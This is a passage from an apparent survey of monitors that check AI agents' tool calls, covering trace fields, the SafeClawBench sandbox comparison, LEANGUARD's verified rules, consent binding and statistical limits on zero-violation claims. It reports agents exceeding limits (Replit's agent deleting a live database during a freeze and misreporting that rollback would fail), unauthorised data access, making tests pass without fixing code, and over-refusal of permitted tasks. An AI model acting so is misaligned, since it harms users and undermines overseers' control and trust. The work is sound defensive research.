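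The same limit applies to agents at work. If the office assistant runs overnight with nobody there to approve its actions, a rule that requires approval for each deletion blocks every deletion until morning. The operator can give general approval in advance, but then the monitor can't use approvals to tell which deletions the user wants.

### Twelve fields for a better trace

Missing fields limit the rules too. None of AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge records real times or the state of the objects that an agent changes. Kekatos and colleagues propose that each event in a trace should have twelve fields:

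| Fields | What they would record | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | When the event happened | Whether an approval is too old |
| `actor`, `session_id` | Who acted, and in which session | Whether a person or the agent approved |
| `tool`, `action` | The function and the type of action | Whether a rule applies to the call |
| `object`, `recipient` | What the call affects and who receives it | Whether the approval was for the same record or person |
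| `source`, `trust_domain` | Where information came from and how far to trust it | Whether a stranger's text supplied a value |
| `approval_id` | Which approval the call relies on | Whether that approval exists and covers the call |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The object's state before and after the call | Whether the object changed after the approval |

The researchers argue that recording these fields adds little overhead, because the host has all of them when the agent calls a tool. But the host can't have `state_after` until the tool has finished, so a live monitor can use it only for later calls.

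They also warn that a newly added field may stay empty. For example, `approval_id` has no value if the user never gets a turn in which to approve an action. Even a complete record can be wrong about the world. An investigator can use `approval_id` to find a click but can't tell from it what the person understood.

### Tests that stand in for safety

Some predicates check a fact that is easier to measure than the one that matters. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a simplified version of the 1993 crash of Lufthansa flight 2904. The pilots should be able to use reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. The system can't observe that movement directly, so it enables reverse thrust when a sensor detects that the wheels are turning. This works only if the wheels turn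 whenever the plane moves on the runway. If they slide on a wet surface instead, the system meets its specification but keeps reverse thrust disabled when the pilots need it.

"Tests passed" is a similar substitute for "the code is safe". A monitor can reliably require that the test command ran after the last edit and reported success. But the tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and some test programs report success even when they find no tests to run. Unless the operator forbids changes to the test files, an agent can also make the tests pass without fixing the code.

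Web services return a similar signal. A server normally replies with the status code 200 after handling a request. Steinder and Franke point out that this code is no evidence that the result is correct, and that agents' planning failures can also produce it. A monitor that turns every such reply into completed(payment) may therefore record a payment to the wrong account as a success.

### Text checks and harm in a sandbox

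A model's written answer is also a poor substitute for what an agent does with tools. Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeClawBench*, tested five models on 600 attack tasks, each with four sets of safety instructions, which gives 12,000 combinations. They checked every combination in two ways:

- In the text-based check, the model's instructions described tools but gave it no working ones. A language model then judged whether the answer went along with the attacker's goal.
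- In the sandbox check, the model could use tools on simulated files, emails, databases and other stores. A program with fixed rules then examined whether the calls had caused harm.

The sandbox check found harm in 347 combinations, and 291 of these (83.9%) had passed the text-based check. The table also includes the combinations without harm.

| Text-based check | Harm in the sandbox | No harm in the sandbox | Share with harm |
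|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 291 | 9,875 | 2.9% |
| Failed | 56 | 1,778 | 3.1% |

The 83.9% is close to the overall pass rate of the text-based check, which was 84.7% of all combinations. In this pooled data, a pass therefore gave almost no information about whether the same task would lead to harm in the sandbox.

The two checks used separate model calls, with different prompts, tools and permissions, so the text judge was not given the runs in which the harm occurred. Tian and colleagues therefore warn against treating the 291 cases as harms that the judge failed to detect. To measure how well a judge can supply a predicate for a live monitor, researchers would have to give it the same run that the sandbox examines.

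The result is more relevant to an operator who tests a model in conversation and then trusts it with tools. The text-based check also overstated the benefit of extra safety instructions. The models failed it in 28.0% of cases without them and 9.1% with a detailed set, a fall of about two thirds. In the sandbox, the same instructions reduced harm from 124 to 76 cases out of 3,000, a fall of 39%.

### A database deleted during a freeze

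In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems.

The software allowed the deletion even though the user had forbidden it. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live database during development sessions. The published accounts describe no technical barrier enforcing the freeze and do not show whether a tool-call monitor was running. A monitor could have enforced the freeze only if someone had expressed it as a predicate, such as frozen(database), and the monitor had recognised the command as a change to that database.

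The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data manually. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, which conflicts with Fortune's report of the recovery. The agent's mistake about the rollback is a reason not to let an agent's own statements set a predicate such as recoverable(x). It also makes the agent's later explanation that it had panicked weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

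Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. With separate databases, an agent in a development session can delete only test data, unless it has other access to the live system. Its monitor then doesn't need to infer the target database from each command.

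## What a report of zero violations establishes

Suppose the office assistant works for a month under its monitor, and the log shows that no call broke a rule. The operator would like to conclude that the assistant did no harm. That conclusion follows from four premises:

- Intent: if the facts are true, a call that satisfies the rules causes none of the harms the operator wants to prevent.
- Facts: the facts that the monitor evaluates are true when the call takes effect.
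- Mediation: every consequential effect passes through the monitor first.
- Checking: the monitor allows a call only if the call satisfies the rules on the supplied facts.

Suppose the assistant caused a harm. The mediation premise implies that the monitor allowed the call that caused it, and the checking premise implies that this call satisfied the rules on the supplied facts. Those facts were true, so the intent premise implies that the call was harmless, which contradicts the supposition. If any premise fails, harm can occur even though the log shows no violations.

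| Premise | What defeats it | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Harmful values, harmful text or combined steps that no rule forbids | Review of the rules against the written policy |
| Facts | A false predicate, such as approved(x) when no person approved | Trusted records and tests of the labelling |
| Mediation | An effect outside the trace, such as an upload by `tidy.sh` | Sandboxes and checks in the operating system |
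| Checking | A bug that lets a payment through without the approval a rule requires | A computer-checked proof |

A proof about a monitor usually covers only whether the monitor checks the policy correctly. Palumbo and colleagues make the policy's author responsible for ensuring that the policy expresses what was intended, because FORGE cannot add a condition that the policy omits.

### What LEANGUARD's proof covers

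LEANGUARD, the monitor by Sankar and colleagues, shows how far such a proof reaches. Let c be the context of a proposed call, which includes the call itself, the facts about the environment and the history. Let p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply. The admission rule is

allow(c) ↔ (some p holds) and (every r holds) and (no f holds) and (no check failed with an error).

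Because of the last condition, missing data, such as a blocklist that failed to load, leads to a refusal, and so do software faults. In the customer-service tests, LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of such faults, though no rule forbade them.

Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of the rules twice, once as a program that runs and once in an independent temporal logic, and prove that the two definitions agree on every possible history. So whenever LEANGUARD returns "allow", the call satisfies the logical version of the admission rule. Lean checks the proof once, when the operator builds the policy, so the monitor does not have to prove anything during a run.

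Testing could not establish this, because the theorem covers histories that no tester has tried. But the theorem does not prove that the facts are true, that every consequential call reaches LEANGUARD, or that the rules are right. Sankar and colleagues state these as assumptions.

Even the checking premise can depend on code that has not been proved correct. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes another monitor with a core verified in Lean, but ordinary Python code translates the policy, passes calls to the core and starts the tools. The guarantee assumes that this Python code and Lean's compiler work correctly.

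### Rules that miss the intention

LEANGUARD's customer-service policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools. A language model drafted them from the written policies, and the researchers corrected the drafts by hand. They formalised only the parts that a tool monitor can enforce. The theorem would still be true even if they had overlooked a condition.

Agenra's main example shows how easily this happens. The agent should extract the public fields of a private report and email them to Alice once. The monitor correctly enforced three versions of the policy for this task, but the first two had gaps. The first required the text to be public and the recipient to be Alice's address from a designated directory, so it would also have let the agent send Alice unrelated public text. The second also required the text to come from the extraction tool, but an agent could run that tool on an attacker's document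 and send the result. The third closed this gap by adding a rule about the tool's input.

Later changes can also make the intent premise false. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues raised the sending limit, every workflow the old policy allowed still worked, but the new policy also allowed a second approved email, which the original task ruled out.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) partly automates checking rules against a written manual. One language model translates the manual into formal rules, while another writes example runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the results of applying the rules and returns any disagreement for revision. The paper describes agreement as some evidence that the rules match the manual, but not as proof that they capture every requirement. Both models may misread an ambiguous clause in the same way.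 During a run, another language model turns the task and the tools' text into formal facts, so the accuracy of those facts also depends on a model's judgement.

### Consent to one exact call

Since the agent's word is not evidence of consent, LEANGUARD ties each customer's confirmation to one call:

1. The host builds a proposal with the action, its arguments, the affected resource and the details that the customer will read. It adds a digest, a short code that changes when the relevant database records change.
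2. The customer confirms the proposal on a trusted screen.
3. LEANGUARD accepts the confirmation only if the call matches the proposal, the customer has not withdrawn consent, and no earlier call has used it.

Suppose a customer confirms a refund of 40 to a credit card.

| What happens next | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent requests that refund | Allow |
| The agent requests 400 instead | Refuse, because the amount differs |
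| The agent requests the refund of 40 again | Refuse, because the first request used the confirmation |
| An employee changes the order before the refund | Refuse, because the digest differs |

Agenra is stricter about text. If an agent produces a new summary that matches the approved one word for word, the old approval does not cover it.

LEANGUARD's theorem guarantees that a matching, unused confirmation exists for every call that needs one, but it does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a confirmation. In the customer-service tests, a language model stood in for the trusted screen and sometimes recorded consent wrongly, in one case leaving out the customer's payment limit.

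### No forbidden calls, and a judge that still objected

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Sankar and colleagues ran its 278 tasks with five Qwen models under three conditions.

| | No guard | LEANGUARD with a bare refusal | LEANGUARD with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes flagged by the judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
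| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from the design, as did Agent-C's perfect conformance, because a forbidden call is defined as one that LEANGUARD's own rules block. The 33 calls in the first column are more informative, because they show that the rules prevented calls these models would otherwise have made. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not check consent when they replayed the unguarded runs.

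LEANGUARD's own rules were also used to compare it with two other guards. In 1,390 episodes per setup, a forbidden call ran in 22 with ToolSafe, 36 with Progent and 28 with no guard. This is weak evidence that LEANGUARD is the better guard, since any monitor would score perfectly against its own rules.

The judge was a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, which checked the executed calls against the full written policy. It was one of the five models under test, so it judged some of its own calls. LEANGUARD had allowed all 182 calls that the judge flagged in the guarded runs. Sankar and colleagues sorted them by reason.

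| Reason for the flag | Calls | Likely source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD had a matching confirmation, but the judge found no consent in the conversation | 71 | A false confirmation or an error by the judge |
| The judge lacked a fact that LEANGUARD had, such as a recorded trip abroad | 37 | The judge |
| The agent transferred the customer to a person | 23 | No rule covers this |
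| The agent handled the customer's requests in a different order | 23 | The judge, because the written policy does not regulate the order |
| The judge wanted consent where LEANGUARD requires none | 18 | No rule covers this |
| Other actions without a rule | 5 | No rule covers this |
| The call only read data | 5 | Unclear |

The judge was probably wrong about 60 of these calls, in the second and fourth rows. Another 46 involve actions that no rule covers, so they may be failures of the intent premise. The 71 disputes over consent are the hardest to interpret. The researchers sorted the calls by fixed criteria and did not settle each dispute, so the table does not give a true violation rate. It does show that some policies can be broken and some records of consent can be false even when there are zero forbidden calls.

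With LEANGUARD in place and explaining its refusals, overall task completion fell by only 1.8 percentage points, which was within the range of chance. On the shop's tasks, however, completion fell by 7.9 points.

### Safety from refusing every change

The results on DTap, the collection of attacks on agents, involved a much larger trade-off. Sankar and colleagues allowed the agents to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything. The table compares runs with and without LEANGUARD.

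| Domains | Direct attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| All except medical | 59.9% → 2.5% | 60.2% → 24.3% |
| Telecom | 55.1% → 2.4% | 75.1% → 75.3% |
| Finance | 35.6% → 0.0% | 86.7% → 0.0% |

In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, LEANGUARD stopped most attacks without reducing the completion of harmless tasks. In finance, it stopped every attack, but the agents also completed none of the harmless tasks. Zero violations in finance is therefore not evidence that LEANGUARD can distinguish a fraudulent trade from a legitimate one.

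The researchers examined 1,918 harmless cases that the agents solved without LEANGUARD but failed with it. LEANGUARD had refused to register a medical patient in 992 of them and had refused a change that nobody had permitted in 810 others. If operators granted such permissions, the agents would complete much of this work, but some attacks could then use the same permissions. Sankar and colleagues therefore call the protection in domains that need changes an upper bound.

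LEANGUARD also stopped calls whose effects it could not determine. These made up 13% of the calls it stopped during attacks outside the medical domain. Across all guarded DTap runs, it stopped 5,792 such calls, almost half of them general shell commands. Stopping them preserves the guarantee, but an agent that needs a shell cannot work under this policy. The guarantee does not cover attacks that need only a reply from the agent.

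### Pairs that differ in one fact

A tester can look for failures of the other premises by building pairs of runs that differ in one hidden fact. The tester knows the fact but does not give it to the monitor. For the deletion of `budget.xlsx`, the test has four steps:

1. Record a run in which the assistant proposes the deletion while a second copy exists.
2. Remove the second copy from the simulated backup server, change nothing else, and replay the same calls.
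3. Have a person confirm that the first deletion is harmless and the second harmful.
4. Run the monitor on both and compare the verdicts.

| Harmless run | Harmful run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Block | The monitor is right on both |
| Allow | Allow | A miss |
| Block | Block | A false alarm |
| Block | Allow | Both errors at once |

If the verdicts are the same, comparing the monitor's two observations shows whether the cause is a blind spot or a fault in the rules or labelling.

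Testing a monitor on pairs of one attack and one similar harmless run prevents it from scoring well just by detecting something that is more common in attacks. Suppose 90% of attacks in a collection include a payment, but only 30% of harmless runs do. A rule that blocks every payment would have a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, so it would seem to be useful for telling attacks from harmless runs. On pairs in which both runs contain the same payment, it would block both runs and get no pair right.

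Ordinary test data seldom contains such pairs. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that most unsafe runs in its data differ from any harmless run in several ways at once. Its controlled tests use 180 pairs in which someone had altered a harmless run to make it unsafe. In another 258 pairs, both runs come from the same simulated situation and are nearly equal in length. *ATBench* (2026) also builds safe and unsafe runs in pairs, and people audited the whole collection. But it labels only complete runs, so it cannot show whether a monitor would have intervened before the harm.

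*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. It uses families of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow but vary in whether an action looks risky and whether the agent has permission for it. Across 1,000 families, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of the tasks that looked routine but were forbidden, but completed only 28.7% of those that looked risky but were permitted. A test with only the forbidden tasks would have made it look nearly perfect. In 16 of the 17 systems tested, the most common error was failing only the permitted task.

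Replaying the same calls matters because a live agent may act differently for reasons unrelated to the fact being tested. In the DTap experiment, the guarded and unguarded runs started from the same state and the models always chose the most likely next word, yet about 17% of the pairs had already diverged by the first call that LEANGUARD would stop.

A monitor may also be unable to tell who wrote a line of text, as with the planted lines that Kekatos and colleagues used to test their payee rule.

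### No misses in 300 runs

Suppose a tester draws 300 harmful runs at random from those the monitor will face, and the monitor flags all of them. Let m be its true miss rate. If the runs are independent, the probability of this perfect result is

(1 − m)³⁰⁰.

Setting (1 − m)^300, the probability of no misses in 300 runs, equal to 0.05 gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1%. If it were higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one miss more than 95% of the time. For n runs without a miss, the upper bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

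The bound depends on what the 300 runs are.

| Evidence, with no misses observed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 300 independent harmful runs | 1.0% |
| 300 runs, of which only 30 are harmful | 9.5% |
| 10 harmful tasks, each repeated 30 times with the same outcome every time | 26% |
| 300 harmful runs, but the reviewer notices only half of the misses | 2.0% |
| 3,000 independent harmful runs | 0.1% |

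The fourth row reflects a question that medical researchers ask about drug trials. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, when a trial detects no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed and for how long.

Small samples are especially poor at ruling out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000. On a test of 313 requests, the model would still have a 73.1% chance of a perfect score. Reducing this chance below 5% would take about 3,000 requests.

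Published reports of zero often omit the details needed for such a calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares reports of zero or near-zero success from AI developers. OpenAI's result covers repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counts tasks with 30 attempts each, while the Gemini report uses 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. None of these numbers can be used directly as n in the formula. A "0%" reported without counts may also have been rounded down, since 2 failures in 500 are 0.4%.

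These bounds don't apply when an adversary chooses the cases. Suppose the monitor always misses one kind of harmful email, which makes up one in 1,000 of the harmful emails in the tester's population. The chance that a random sample of 300 harmful emails includes none of that kind is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. An attacker who discovers the weakness can send only that kind, which raises the miss rate to 100%. Testers can search for such weaknesses, but a failed search shows only that their methods did not find one.

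*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for monitors that rely on a classifier. These monitors' measured error rates may not carry over to a live agent, even without an attacker, because each blocked call can change what the agent proposes next. Ray also notes that a monitor can meet a statistical limit on misses by blocking everything. A report of no misses is therefore of little use without the false-alarm rate.

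LEANGUARD's theorem is different in this respect. It covers every history, including those an attacker constructs, but only for the checking premise.

### Whether a limited guarantee misleads

A guarantee can do harm if people think it covers more than it does. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates that put an upper limit on the chance of an agent completing a dangerous task within a given number of attempts. According to the paper, the main risk is that people will misuse these certificates as unconditional safety claims. The certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and different assumptions can greatly change the number of attempts a certificate permits.

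False confidence can also lead an operator to give an agent more authority. Suppose an unmonitored assistant makes 100 payments a month, one of them harmful. A monitor that stops 90% of harmful payments would reduce this to one every ten months. If the operator then lets the assistant make 2,000 payments a month, two harmful ones will get through each month. The monitor reduces total harm only if the number of payments grows less than tenfold.

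A limited guarantee still protects the operator better than no guarantee. Palumbo and colleagues tested agents that assess drug safety and gave them written instructions about which data they could access. In 15 trials, the agents accessed data from the US Food and Drug Administration without authorisation 40 times. With FORGE they never did, and all 15 answers were still correct, although the trials took about 20% longer.

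Enforcement can help an agent finish its work, because blocking a wrong action gives the agent a chance to choose a better one. On τ²-bench, FORGE raised the share of completed tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that much simpler checks, written as small Python conditions on arguments and database records, also improved both safety and task success.

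An exact guarantee also narrows the search after an incident. If a customer of the shop loses money despite LEANGUARD, investigators can look first for missing rules, false facts and calls that bypassed the monitor. If a language model were the only guard, they would also have to check whether it had misapplied a correct rule.

The objection about false confidence is therefore better answered by reporting the guarantee's premises than by giving up the guarantee. An accurate report of LEANGUARD's results on τ²-bench would state that no call forbidden by its 45 rules ran in 2,780 guarded episodes with simulated customers. It would also state that a language model supplied the records of consent and that the rules do not cover transfers to human staff.
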